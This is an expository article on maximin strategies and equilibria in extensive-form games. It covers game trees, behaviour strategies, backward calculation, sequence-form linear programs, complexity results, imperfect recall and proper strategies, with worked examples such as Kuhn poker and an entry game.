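# Maximin Strategies and Maximin Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games

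## Game trees, strategies and guaranteed payoffs

A maximin strategy is a plan of play that maximises the payoff a player is guaranteed whatever the other players do. To choose one, a player needs to know what the others could do but doesn't need to predict what they will do. In a maximin equilibrium, a later concept, players guard only against changes of strategy that would benefit the player making them. Both concepts become more complicated when players move in turn, because a player may learn something between moves and because what someone plans to do late in the game can influence what others do early on.

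### The game tree

An extensive-form game is represented as a tree. Play starts at the root. Each decision node is a point where a player must move, the branches leaving it are the available actions, and each path ends at a terminal node that lists one numerical payoff for each player. Payoffs reflect whatever the players care about, which need not be money. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, warns against assuming that players are selfish and greedy, and distinguishes the rules alone from a full game, which also specifies each player's preferences over the outcomes.

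Some nodes belong to chance, a fictitious player that picks among the branches with fixed, known probabilities. In *Foundations of extensive-form games*, Farina (2024) gives the example of Kuhn poker, a two-player game. The dealer gives each player one card from a shuffled deck of Jack, Queen and King, so each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6. Player 1 then checks or bets a dollar. If player 1 bets, player 2 folds or calls. If player 1 checks, player 2 checks or bets, and if player 2 bets, player 1 folds or calls.

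In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the Queen does not know whether the opponent has the Jack or the King. The tree has a separate node for each case, and the two nodes form an information set, which is a set of decision points that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. The game has twelve information sets, six for each player. Every node in an information set must have the same available actions, because otherwise the player could tell the nodes apart. If every information set in a game contains a single node, as in chess, the game has perfect information.

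This ignorance can also arise without hidden cards. In an example from Bonanno, a professor prints an exam on white and pink paper, and the two versions may or may not have the same questions. A student who has not studied can copy from a neighbour or hand in a blank sheet. Copying earns an A if the versions are identical and an F if they differ, while a blank sheet earns a C either way. The student moves after the professor without knowing whether the versions differ, so both of the student's nodes lie in one information set. Game theorists use the same device to represent simultaneous moves in a tree. They place one player's move first and put the other player's resulting nodes in one information set.

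Most of the theory assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. In *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) define it using a player's record of all the actions he or she has taken and all the information sets he or she has encountered. A game has perfect recall if, for each player, any two nodes in the same information set have the same record. If the records differed, a player who remembered them could tell the nodes apart. A driver who reaches a junction and cannot remember whether the last turn was left or right, or cannot remember having turned at all, lacks perfect recall.

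A subgame is a part of the tree that could stand as a game by itself. It starts at a node that is alone in its information set, includes everything that follows from that node, and does not split any information set. The whole game is a subgame of itself. Kuhn poker has no other subgames, since each of its information sets contains two nodes.

### Pure, mixed and behaviour strategies

A pure strategy specifies one action for each of a player's information sets, including those that play may never reach. Sakos (2025) gives a small example in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games*. Player 1 chooses X or Y, and player 2 sees the choice. After X, player 2 chooses between A, with payoffs (3, 2), and B, with payoffs (0, 0), where player 1's payoff is listed first. After Y, player 2 chooses between C, with payoffs (1, 1), and D, with payoffs (2, 3). Player 2 moves only once in any play of this game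 but has four pure strategies, because each strategy must specify an action after X and an action after Y. For instance, "AD" means A after X and D after Y.

| Player 2's plan | Player 1 chooses X | Player 1 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **AC** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **AD** | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **BC** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **BD** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Any finite tree can be converted into a table of this kind, though the table can be far bigger than the tree. In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two actions at each, so each has 64 pure strategies. The table therefore has 4,096 cells, while the tree has 24 decision nodes.

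Players can also randomise, in one of two ways. With a mixed strategy, a player draws one complete plan at random before play begins and then follows it. With a behaviour strategy, the player randomises independently at each information set, using probabilities fixed for that set. For example, player 2 in Sakos's game could use the behaviour strategy of playing A with probability 0.6 after X, and C with probability 0.5 after Y. The matching mixed strategy puts probability 0.3 on AC, 0.3 on AD, 0.2 on BC and 0.2 on BD.

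Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, one that leads to each node of the tree with the same probability (Foo and Schipper, 2025, *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*). Sakos calculates the behaviour strategy's probability for an action by dividing two probabilities given by the mixed strategy. The first is the probability of the plans that make all the player's own earlier choices on the way to the action and then choose it. The second is the probability of all plans that make those earlier choices.

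Suppose the forgetful driver turns twice and cannot recall the first turn at the second junction. A mixed strategy can put probability one half on "left, then left" and one half on "right, then right", so that the two turns always agree. No behaviour strategy can produce this distribution, because the driver randomises separately at each junction and the second turn cannot depend on the forgotten first one. If both directions are possible at the first junction, the turns will sometimes disagree. With perfect recall, a player loses nothing by planning one information set at a time.

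### Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium

A strategy profile is a list of strategies, one for each player. Write sᵢ for player i's strategy, s₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else, and uᵢ for player i's expected payoff. A profitable deviation is a change of strategy that gives the deviator strictly more while the others' strategies stay fixed. A profile s* is a Nash equilibrium if nobody has one, that is, if for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ

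uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s*₋ᵢ).

The table above contains three Nash equilibria in pure strategies: (X, AC), (X, AD) and (Y, BD). In the last, player 1 chooses Y because player 2 plans to answer X with B, which would leave both players with 0. This is odd because player 2 would get 2 by answering X with A instead. The plan is harmless to player 2 only because player 1 believes it and never plays X.

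Reinhard Selten devised a stricter concept in 1965 to deal with such cases. Selten (1975) wrote in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* that its purpose was to exclude "disequilibrium behavior" on "unreached subgames". A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play does not reach. In Sakos's game, player 2 must therefore choose A after X and D after Y. Player 1 then gets 3 from X and 2 from Y and chooses X, so only (X, AD) is subgame perfect. (X, AC) has the same payoffs but is not subgame perfect, because C would be a mistake if player 1 chose Y.

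Every finite game with perfect recall has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in behaviour strategies. Lecture notes from NYU contain a proof that uses Kuhn's theorem and induction on the number of nonterminal nodes.

### The maximin value

An equilibrium is a statement about a whole profile, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy does well only if the others follow theirs. The maximin value concerns one player alone. For each of the player's own strategies, find the lowest expected payoff that the others could bring about; then choose the strategy for which this lowest payoff is highest. In symbols,

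vᵢ = max over sᵢ of [ min over s₋ᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ].

The number vᵢ is player i's maximin value, or security level, and a strategy that attains it is a maximin strategy. The maximum is over mixed strategies, but given perfect recall, maximizing over behaviour strategies gives the same value. With three or more players, the minimum is over all combinations of the others' strategies, including those that none of them would have reason to choose.

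The mathematician Émile Borel formulated the concepts of a strategic game and a mixed strategy in the 1920s, according to HET Website's *Émile Borel, 1871-1956*. In 1928, John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. He and the economist Oskar Morgenstern extended the theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which Bonanno calls the discipline's breakthrough.

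The unprepared student's maximin strategy is to hand in the blank sheet, because copying can end in an F and the blank sheet guarantees at least a C. This is true however likely the professor is to have written two versions. A ranking of the grades is enough to identify the strategy, because tossing a coin between copying and not copying would only add some risk of an F.

Randomising often raises the payoff a player can guarantee. In a version of Sakos's game where player 2 chooses A or B without seeing player 1's move, the payoffs are (3, 2) for X and A, (0, 0) for X and B, (1, 1) for Y and A, and (2, 3) for Y and B. Player 1 can guarantee only 0 by always playing X, or 1 by always playing Y. If player 1 instead plays X with probability p, the expected payoff is 1 + 2p against A and 2 − 2p against B. Both equal 1.5 at p = 1/4, and any other p makes one of them smaller, so player 1's maximin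 value is 1.5. This calculation requires payoffs that can be meaningfully averaged, and a ranking of outcomes is not enough for that.

If player 2 can again see player 1's move, the plan BC gives player 1 a payoff of 0 after X and 1 after Y. Any probability on X therefore lowers player 1's guarantee, and player 1's maximin value falls to 1. Player 2's maximin value rises from 1.5 to 2, which the plan AD guarantees. The payoff a player can guarantee thus depends on what the other players know when they move, even if the payoffs at the ends of the tree stay the same.

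The formula contains only player i's payoffs. In the original game, player 1's guarantee is 1 because player 2 might answer Y with C, even though C gives player 2 a payoff of 1 and D gives 3. A maximin player guards against that answer regardless of player 2's incentives. This may seem prudent, since people make mistakes and act out of spite, or wasteful, since it guards against moves that would hurt the person who makes them.

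### The entry game

A standard example for such questions is a firm deciding whether to enter another firm's market. *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) uses a game of this type to illustrate subgame perfection. In the version here, the entrant moves first and either stays out, leaving the incumbent alone in the market, or enters. If it enters, the incumbent sees this and either fights, for example through a price war that costs both firms money, or accommodates and shares the market. The entrant's payoff is listed first, followed by the incumbent's.

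```
Entrant
 ├─ stay out ──────────────────── (0, 2)
 └─ enter ─── Incumbent
               ├─ fight ───────── (−1, −1)
               └─ accommodate ─── (1, 1)
```

The game has perfect information, and each firm has one information set and two pure strategies. Apart from the whole game there is one subgame, which starts where the incumbent moves. The table looks like this:

| | Fight if entry occurs | Accommodate if entry occurs |
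|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Enter** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

The two cells of the upper row are identical because the incumbent's plan doesn't affect the payoffs when the entrant stays out. The table also leaves out the order of moves, so it would look the same if the incumbent had to choose between fighting and accommodating without knowing whether the entrant had come in.

### Pareto dominance

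Economists use Pareto dominance to compare outcomes for several players at once. Each outcome is a list of payoffs, and one list Pareto-dominates another if it gives no player less and at least one player more. In the entry game, (1, 1) and (0, 2) both Pareto-dominate (−1, −1), because both firms do better without a price war. Neither (0, 2) nor (1, 1) dominates the other, since the entrant prefers (1, 1) and the incumbent prefers (0, 2). Pareto dominance therefore ranks only some pairs, and a set of lists can have several members that no other member dominates.

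The lists can consist of guarantees as well as payoffs from an actual play of the game. In Sakos's original game, the strategies X and AC guarantee the two players 0 and 1, while Y and AD guarantee them 1 and 2, so the list of guarantees (1, 2) Pareto-dominates (0, 1). But the players receive 3 and 2 if they use X and AC, and 2 and 3 if they use Y and AD, and neither of these lists of payoffs dominates the other.

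## Finding a maximin strategy in a game tree

In principle, a player could find a maximin strategy by listing every plan and checking each one against everything the other players might do. Even in Kuhn poker, that means comparing 64 plans with 64 replies, not counting randomised plans. Working directly on the tree usually takes much less computation, though how much less depends on what the players see, what they remember and whether the game includes chance moves.

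### Perfect information

The tree below has moves by three players and by chance, and each player sees all earlier moves. The numbers are player 1's payoffs, the only ones that affect player 1's maximin value.

```
Player 1
 ├─ L ─── Player 2
 │         ├─ a ─── Player 3
 │         │         ├─ e ──── 9
 │         │         └─ f ──── 6
 │         └─ b ─── Chance
 │                   ├─ 1/2 ── 8
 │                   └─ 1/2 ── Player 1
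 │                              ├─ g ── 2
 │                              └─ h ── 0
 └─ R ─── Player 3
           ├─ j ────────────── 4
           └─ k ─── Player 2
                     ├─ m ──── 10
                     └─ n ──── 7
```

We find player 1's maximin value by working backwards from the ends of the tree. Each of player 1's nodes gets the highest value among the nodes that immediately follow it, each of player 2's and player 3's nodes gets the lowest, and each chance node gets the average, weighted by probability.

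After a, player 3 would choose f, so that node is worth 6. At the end of the b branch, player 1 would choose g and receive 2, so the chance node is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5. That is less than 6, so player 2 would choose b, and L is worth 5. After R, player 3 would choose j, which gives player 1 only 4, because player 2 would hold player 1 to 7 after k. R is therefore worth 4. Player 1's maximin value is 5, and the maximin strategy is to choose L at the root and g at the end of the b branch.

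This calculation merges players 2 and 3 into a single opponent. Sturtevant and Korf (2000) call the result a "paranoid" two-player game in *On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games*. Merging them does not change the maximin value here, because each of them already knows the whole history. Player 1 gains nothing by randomising, since an average of two values is never higher than the larger one. Schmid (2021) notes in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that a game of perfect information always has a deterministic optimal strategy.

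The value of 5 is an average, since player 1 receives 8 or 2 with equal probability if player 2 chooses b. A player who also wanted protection from bad luck would take the minimum at the chance node. L would then be worth 2, and R would be the better choice. The standard definition averages over chance because the players know its probabilities.

A computer can often skip part of the tree. Once it has found that L is worth 5 and that j leads to a payoff of 4, it can skip what follows k, because R cannot be worth more than 4. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. Even without pruning, the calculation visits each node once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

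Each player's maximin strategy requires a separate calculation. In the entry game, the entrant can guarantee itself 0 by staying out, whereas entering risks −1 if the incumbent fights. The incumbent can guarantee itself 1 by accommodating if the entrant enters.

### Why randomising can raise the guarantee

When some moves are hidden, we can no longer treat each node separately. In the next tree, player 1 can stop (S) and get a payoff of 1, or go on (G). After G, player 2 chooses l or r, and player 1 then chooses U or D without seeing player 2's choice. The two starred nodes form one information set.

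```
Player 1
 ├─ S ─────────────────── 1
 └─ G ─── Player 2
           ├─ l ─── Player 1*
           │         ├─ U ── 4
           │         └─ D ── 0
           └─ r ─── Player 1*
                     ├─ U ── 0
                     └─ D ── 2
```

Player 1 must choose the same action after l and after r. Playing G therefore guarantees 0 whether player 1 then chooses U or D, so the best pure strategy is to stop and take 1. Solving the game node by node would wrongly suggest that G guarantees 2, because player 1 would choose U after l and D after r.

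Suppose instead that player 1 goes on and then chooses U with probability p. The expected payoff is 4p if player 2 chooses l, and 2(1 − p) if player 2 chooses r. At p = 1/3 both equal 4/3. Randomising therefore raises player 1's guarantee from 1, the payoff from stopping, to 4/3, and makes going on the better first move.

It helps because player 2 has to choose one action against the whole distribution. Write pₐ for the probability that player 1 takes action a, and b for player 2's action. For any payoffs,

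min over b of Σₐ pₐ u(a, b) ≥ Σₐ pₐ [ min over b of u(a, b) ].

The left side is player 1's guarantee when player 2 cannot see a. The right side is the guarantee when player 2 can see a and choose a reply to it. This is why player 1's maximin value in Sakos's game was lower when player 2 could see the move. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025) show in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* that the minimax theorem fails for pure strategies. Their example is Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ.

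In this small tree, the part after G is a subgame, so player 1 can solve it first and then compare its value with 1. Kuhn poker has no subgame to start from. The value of calling with the Queen depends on how often the opponent bets with the Jack and with the King, which depends on how often the player calls, so the player has to solve all the information sets together.

### The sequence form

Behaviour strategies look like the natural variables for this, since they need only one probability per action. But they make the expected payoff awkward to maximise. If player 1 chooses G with probability g and U with probability p, and player 2 chooses l with probability q, player 1's expected payoff is

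(1 − g) + 4gpq + 2g(1 − p)(1 − q).

This expression multiplies g by p, both of which player 1 chooses. In a longer game, such products can have many factors. Von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* replaces each product with a single variable.

A sequence is the list of a player's own actions on the way to some point in the tree. Its realisation weight is the product of the probabilities with which the player takes those actions. In the small game, player 1's sequences are the empty sequence, S, G, GU and GD. The empty sequence has weight 1, and the other weights must be nonnegative and satisfy

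x_S + x_G = 1 and x_GU + x_GD = x_G.

The weight that arrives at an information set splits among the actions there. If player 1 goes on with probability 0.6 and then chooses U half the time, x_G is 0.6, and x_GU and x_GD are both 0.3. The behaviour strategy's probability of U is x_GU / x_G. If x_G is zero, any probability of U gives the same weights, which is one reason to ask later whether a maximin plan remains optimal during play.

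With perfect recall, a player always reaches a given information set by the same sequence of their own actions, so each information set contributes one linear equation.

With y_l and y_r as the weights of player 2's two actions, the expected payoff becomes

x_S + 4x_GU y_l + 2x_GD y_r.

For fixed y this is linear in x, and for fixed x it is linear in y. Given player 1's weights, player 2 will choose whichever of 4x_GU and 2x_GD is smaller. Let w stand for the smaller one. Player 1's maximin strategy then solves this linear program:

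```
maximise     x_S + w
subject to   x_S + x_G = 1
             x_GU + x_GD = x_G
             w ≤ 4 x_GU
             w ≤ 2 x_GD
             x_S, x_G, x_GU, x_GD ≥ 0
```

For a fixed x_G, the best split makes 4x_GU and 2x_GD equal, so x_GU = x_G/3 and w = 4x_G/3. The objective is then 1 + x_G/3, which is highest at x_G = 1. Player 1 therefore always goes on, chooses U with probability 1/3 and guarantees a payoff of 4/3, as before.

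Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value that has a variable for each constraint of the first. Here the dual is player 2's problem of holding player 1 down:

```
minimise     u₀
subject to   y_l + y_r = 1
             u₀ ≥ 1
             u₀ ≥ u₁
             u₁ ≥ 4 y_l
             u₁ ≥ 2 y_r
             y_l, y_r ≥ 0
```

The variable u₁ is an upper limit on what player 1 can get after G, and u₀ is an upper limit for the game as a whole. The constraint u₀ ≥ 1 is there because player 1 can always stop. Player 2's best choice is y_l = 1/3 and y_r = 2/3, which makes both limits 4/3.

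In a larger game, the first program has one variable like w for each of player 2's information sets. Each action there sets a ceiling on that variable. The ceiling adds up the payoffs at the ends to which the action leads directly, weighted by player 1's realisation weights and the chance probabilities, and the variables of any later information sets of player 2 to which it leads. The program thus works backwards through player 2's decisions while treating player 1's weights as unknowns. In matrix notation, where A contains player 1's payoffs for pairs of sequences and Ex = e and Fy = f are the two players' weight equations, the two programs are

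maximise fᵀv subject to Ex = e, Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx, x ≥ 0

and

minimise eᵀu subject to Fy = f, Eᵀu ≥ Ay, y ≥ 0.

Their size is proportional to the size of the tree, while the strategy table can be exponentially larger. In one of von Stengel's examples, player 2 picks one of ℓ branches, and player 1 sees which one and answers with one of two moves. Player 1 has 2^ℓ pure strategies but only 2ℓ + 1 sequences. With 20 branches, that is 1,048,576 pure strategies and 41 sequences. In Kuhn poker, each player has only 13 sequences.

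I. V. Romanovskii published an equivalent program in the early 1960s, but English-speaking researchers overlooked it for decades. Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave an algorithm that finds a maximin behaviour strategy in polynomial time when the game has perfect recall. They used realisation weights for one player only and kept the other's pure strategies, of which there can be exponentially many. Together with von Stengel, they later used weights for both players, which produced the compact programs above.

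The method finds player 1's maximin strategy in any two-player game with perfect recall, whether or not the players' interests are opposed. It uses player 1's payoffs in A and ignores player 2's.

### Several opponents

When player 1 has more than one opponent, the maximin value is the same whether or not the opponents can coordinate, for example by watching the same coin toss before play begins. Once player 1 has fixed a strategy, the payoff against opponents who follow a common coin is an average of the payoffs against pure combinations of their strategies. An average can't be lower than its lowest term, so the opponents can hold player 1 to a payoff at least as low by playing one of those pure combinations, which doesn't require a coin.

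The minimax value reverses the order. It is the lowest level to which the others can hold a player who knows their strategies, including the probabilities, and replies as well as possible:

min over s₋ᵢ of [ max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ].

The opponents now want to be unpredictable, and coordinating can help them do so. Suppose three players choose heads or tails at the same time, and player 1 receives 0 if all three choices match and 4 otherwise.

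- Player 1's maximin value is 2. Tossing a coin guarantees an average of 2, even if both opponents choose heads. If player 1 favours one side, the opponents can both choose that side and push the average lower.
- If the opponents randomise independently, the minimax value is 3. Their best choice is for each to toss a coin, and then whatever player 1 picks, both opponents match it with probability only 1/4.
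- If the opponents can correlate, the minimax value is 2. They choose heads together half the time and tails together half the time, so they match player 1 with probability 1/2.

If the opponents can correlate fully, they act as one player, so the maximin and minimax values are equal by the minimax theorem. Otherwise, the minimax value may be higher.

In a game tree, the order of moves can allow this coordination without any outside device. If player 3 sees player 2's choice before moving and player 1 sees neither, player 2 can toss a coin and player 3 can copy the result. This lowers the minimax value from 3 to 2, and the maximin value stays at 2. Similarly, Gossner and Hörner point out in *When Is the Individually Rational Payoff in a Repeated Game Equal to the Minmax Payoff?* that in repeated games with more than two players, an equilibrium can leave a player with less than the ordinary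 minimax value. This cannot happen with two players, or when everyone observes all past actions.

Unlike sharing a coin before play, sharing information during play can lower the maximin value. Suppose player 1 hides a coin under a cup, player 2 sees which side is up, and player 3 has to guess. If player 2 can't communicate with player 3, player 1 can guarantee winning half the time, but if player 2 can tell player 3 which side is up, player 1 can't guarantee any chance of winning. Merging several opponents into one is therefore safe under perfect information but can give the wrong answer when the opponents have different information.

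The two values also differ in how hard they are to compute. Given a full payoff table, the maximin value is the optimal value of a linear program with one constraint for each combination of the opponents' pure strategies. Hansen, Hansen and colleagues showed that approximating the minimax value against independent opponents to ε log n digits is NP-hard, where n is the size of the game and ε is any positive constant.

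### Pure strategies and moves of chance

A player may want the best guarantee available without randomising. Li and colleagues point out that pure strategies are easier to predict and verify, which matters in safety-critical systems. Plans may also need equipment bought in advance, and a player who chooses a plan at random has to buy the equipment for every plan that might be chosen.

*Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance* (Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) shows how to find a pure maximin strategy in linear time for two-player games with perfect recall and no chance moves. The method is a modified backward calculation. It takes the minimum at the opponent's nodes, as before. At each of the player's information sets, it finds the worst result of each action over all the nodes in the set and chooses the action whose worst result is best. In the small game, U and D could each lead to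 0, so the second information set has value 0. Stopping gives 1, so the pure maximin value is 1.

Taking the worst node is correct because an opponent who knows player 1's pure strategy can predict all of player 1's moves. Without chance moves, each pair of plans produces a single path through the tree, and the opponent can work out in advance where it leads. The opponent therefore gains nothing from seeing player 1's moves, and the calculation can treat each of the opponent's nodes as a separate information set.

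Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen also used the method to list all outcomes of pure Nash equilibria in linear time. An end of the tree is such an outcome if each player has a pure strategy that leads towards it and stops the other from getting more than they would there. In the entry game, (1, 1) and (0, 2) pass this test, the latter because the incumbent can threaten a fight that would leave the entrant with −1. The outcome (−1, −1) fails because the entrant can get 0 by staying out.

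Chance moves break the argument. The same pair of plans now produces several paths, and an opponent who can't distinguish them must choose one action for all. Li and colleagues show how hard this can make the problem with a game based on Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target k. Chance draws one of the n numbers, each with equal probability. The player sees the number, j, and accepts or rejects it. The opponent sees nothing and picks one of two tests:

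| | Player accepts j | Player rejects j |
|---|---|---|
| **"Is the total at least k?"** | nj | 0 |
| **"Is the total at most k?"** | 2k − nj | 2k |

If the numbers that the player plans to accept add up to T, the expected payoff is T under one test and 2k − T under the other. The guarantee is the smaller of the two, and it equals the target k only if T = k. With the list 2, 3, 7 and a target of 9, the player can accept 2 and 7 and guarantee 9. With a target of 6, no selection adds up to 6, and the best guarantee from a pure strategy is 5. Finding the best pure strategy in such games is therefore at least as hard as Subset Sum, which is NP-complete.

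Randomising makes this game easy. If the target is 6, the player can accept each number with probability 1/2, so the expected total and the guarantee are both 6. The player now needs only probabilities that give the right average, which a linear program can find, rather than an exact selection.

Li and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether the maximin value is at least a given number, measuring difficulty against the size of the full tree. They classified the problem by what each side knows. The maximiser is the side whose guarantee is in question, and the minimiser is everyone else. Besides perfect information and perfect recall, they consider a team whose members each have perfect recall but don't share what they see. The last column contains other researchers' earlier results for randomised strategies.

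| Maximiser | Minimiser | Pure, no chance | Pure, with chance | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | Perfect information | P | P | P |
| Perfect information | Perfect recall | P | NP-complete | P |
| Perfect information | Team | P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Perfect recall | Perfect information | P | NP-complete | P |
| Perfect recall | Perfect recall | P | NP-complete | P |
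| Perfect recall | Team | P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Team | Perfect information | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Team | Perfect recall | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Team | Team | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete (behaviour), Δ₂ᴾ-complete (mixed) |

P means that an algorithm can answer the question in polynomial time. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed strategy quickly, but a fast way to find one would also solve every other problem in NP. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a "no" answer, here by examining a damaging reply. Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are thought to be harder still. In these games, even checking a proposed strategy means finding the minimisers' best reply, which is itself hard. Δ₂ᴾ lies between NP and Σ₂ᴾ. In the last column, the results beyond P concern approximate values, since the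 exact value may be irrational.

The table shows that computing the maximin value goes from P to coNP-complete when there are several opponents with separate information, even if player 1 randomises. Correlation doesn't change the value itself.

Finding a maximin strategy is hard when the maximiser is a team, even in games without chance moves. Li and colleagues illustrate this with map colouring. The opponent picks two points of a network and shows one to each of two partners, who can't communicate. Each partner names one of three colours. They win if they name the same colour for the same point and different colours for linked points. They have a pure strategy that always wins if and only if the whole network can be coloured with three colours so that linked points differ, and deciding whether it can is NP-complete.

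With chance moves, finding a player's best pure strategy is NP-hard even if the player has perfect information and only has to guard against two opponent strategies. The Subset Sum game already shows this, because the opponent there has only two strategies. Without chance moves, a player with perfect recall can find the best pure strategy against a short list of opponent strategies in polynomial time.

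### Imperfect recall

A single player who forgets can face the same difficulty as a team, because the player may no longer know what they saw earlier. Koller and Megiddo proved that deciding whether such a player can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard. They also found that the best behaviour strategy may require irrational probabilities.

Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen give an example with one player and no chance. The player chooses L or R three times but can't remember having moved before, so all the decision nodes lie in one information set. Three Ls give −2, three Rs give −1, and any mixture gives 0. If the player chooses L with probability p each time, the expected payoff is

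−2p³ − (1 − p)³,

which is highest at p = √2 − 1, or about 0.414, where it is about −0.34. A linear program with rational numbers in it always has a rational solution if it has one at all, so no such program could produce this p.

A mixed strategy does worse in this game, with a best expected payoff of −1, because the player must choose "always L" or "always R" at random before play begins. In the forgetful driver's game, by contrast, a mixed strategy could achieve things that no behaviour strategy could. Without perfect recall, a player's maximin value can depend on whether mixed or behaviour strategies are available.

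The sequence form also stops being linear. If the driver has forgotten the first turn, the probability z of turning left at the second must be the same whether the first was left or right. The weight of "left, left" must then equal z times the weight of "left", and the weight of "right, left" must equal z times the weight of "right". Each equation contains a product of two unknowns, which the sequence form was designed to avoid.

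In *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall*, Bošanský, Čermák and colleagues (2016) add equations of this kind to the linear program and approximate the products digit by digit. They studied forgetful players because programmers sometimes shrink a large game by making the players forget details, which reduces the number of information sets. But the smaller game may have no Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies, even if the players' interests are directly opposed. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for solving poker games, can also produce a strategy arbitrarily worse than the maximin strategy.

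The algorithm applies to games in which no information set occurs twice on the same path, which rules out the three-move example above. It can reach any desired precision, though the number of steps may grow exponentially with the size of the game. In tests on randomly generated games with up to 5,000 states, it typically finished within a few minutes. The linear programs it solves stay polynomial in size if the opponent has perfect recall, or if everything the opponent forgets can be traced to forgetting their own earlier actions. Otherwise, the programs may need a separate constraint for each of the opponent's pure strategies.

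## Whether a maximin plan stays maximin during play

A player calculates a maximin strategy before the game starts. By the time the player has to move, play has ruled out part of the tree, and the action with the best worst case may no longer be the planned one. This can happen for two unrelated reasons. The opponent may have made a mistake that the plan isn't designed to exploit. Or, even if nobody has made a mistake, the player may have accepted a bad worst case on one branch because another branch offset it, and that other branch can no longer be reached.

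### After an opponent's mistake

In this zero-sum game the opponent moves first. The numbers are the player's payoffs.

```
Opponent
 ├─ end the game ───────────── 0
 └─ continue ─── Player
                  ├─ take ──── 5
                  └─ leave ─── 0
```

The opponent can hold the player to 0 by ending the game, so the player's maximin value is 0. Both of the player's strategies guarantee 0, so both are maximin. If the opponent continues, "take" guarantees 5 and "leave" guarantees 0, so only "take" is still maximin. The two strategies tie at the start because the opponent's best strategy ends the game before the player can move.

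The linear programs of the previous section can return either strategy. *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) describes the result as a player who gladly gives back any "gift" from the opponent. This matters in practice because programmers have used those linear programs to solve poker games with millions of information sets, and human opponents make mistakes.

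The simplest fix is to require a strategy that is maximin in every subgame. Under perfect information, the backward calculation produces such a strategy because it picks the best action at every node, including nodes that a sensible opponent would never let the player reach. It can still leave ties. Suppose the player moves first and either ends the game at 0 or lets the opponent choose between 0 and 1. Both actions guarantee 0, but the player should let the opponent move because that might yield 1.

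Hidden information causes more problems, which Miltersen and Sørensen illustrate with a game they call Matching Pennies on Christmas Morning. Bob hides a penny heads up or tails up, and Alice wins it if she guesses the side. Before she guesses, Bob may also give her a second penny as a gift. Alice can guarantee an average of half a penny by guessing at random, and Bob can prevent her from averaging more by hiding the penny at random and giving no gift. A standard software package returned a maximin strategy in which Alice guesses at random if she gets no gift but always guesses heads if she gets one. After a gift, this guarantees her only one penny, while a random guess would guarantee an average of a penny and a half. Subgame perfection doesn't rule the strategy out, because Alice can't see which side is up, so no subgame starts where she guesses.

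Myerson's proper equilibrium does rule it out. It assumes that players make every possible mistake with some tiny probability, but make larger mistakes much less often than smaller ones. In an ε-proper profile, every pure strategy has positive probability, and if one pure strategy is a worse reply than another, its probability is at most ε times the other's. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such profiles as ε goes to zero. If Alice always guessed heads after a gift, Bob would make a smaller mistake by giving the gift with the penny hidden tails up than with it heads up. The penny would then almost always be tails up after a gift, so Alice should guess tails. The same argument rules out any other bias, so she has to guess at random.

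Miltersen and Sørensen compute such strategies for two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall by solving a series of linear programs. The first finds the value of the game. The next identifies which of the opponent's actions are mistakes, and another maximises the smallest gain from those mistakes while keeping the strategy maximin. The procedure then repeats for the mistakes that still leave some room for choice. It runs in polynomial time. For games with perfect information, a backward calculation finds the strategies in linear time.

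A proper strategy may randomize even under perfect information. Suppose the player chooses Up or Down, and the opponent then moves and can always hold the player to 0. A mistake by the opponent gives the player 1 after Up and 2 after Down. If the opponent expects Down, they can concentrate on avoiding the mistake there. The proper strategy is Up with probability 2/3 and Down with probability 1/3, which makes the opponent's expected loss the same for both mistakes (2/3 × 1 = 1/3 × 2).

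How to use the slack depends on what one assumes about mistakes. *E-Bayesian Solutions of Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form* (Ponssard, 1974) illustrates this with a small poker game. Player 1 gets a high card with probability 1/3 and a low card otherwise, and can drop, raise by 1 or raise by 2. Player 2 then drops or calls without seeing the card. Raising by 1 is always a mistake. After a raise of 1, player 2 loses 1 by dropping, while calling loses 2 against a high card and wins 1 against a low one. Player 2 can call this raise with any probability between 1/2 and 2/3 and still play optimally. Ponssard compares three ways of choosing that probability. The gains in the table are improvements on what player 2's optimal strategy already guarantees against each card.

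| How player 2 chooses | Probability of calling | Gain against a high card | Gain against a low card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the average gain at the original odds of the cards | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Equalise the gains after weighting them by those odds | 8/15 | 2/15 | 1/15 |
| Equalise the gains themselves | 5/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

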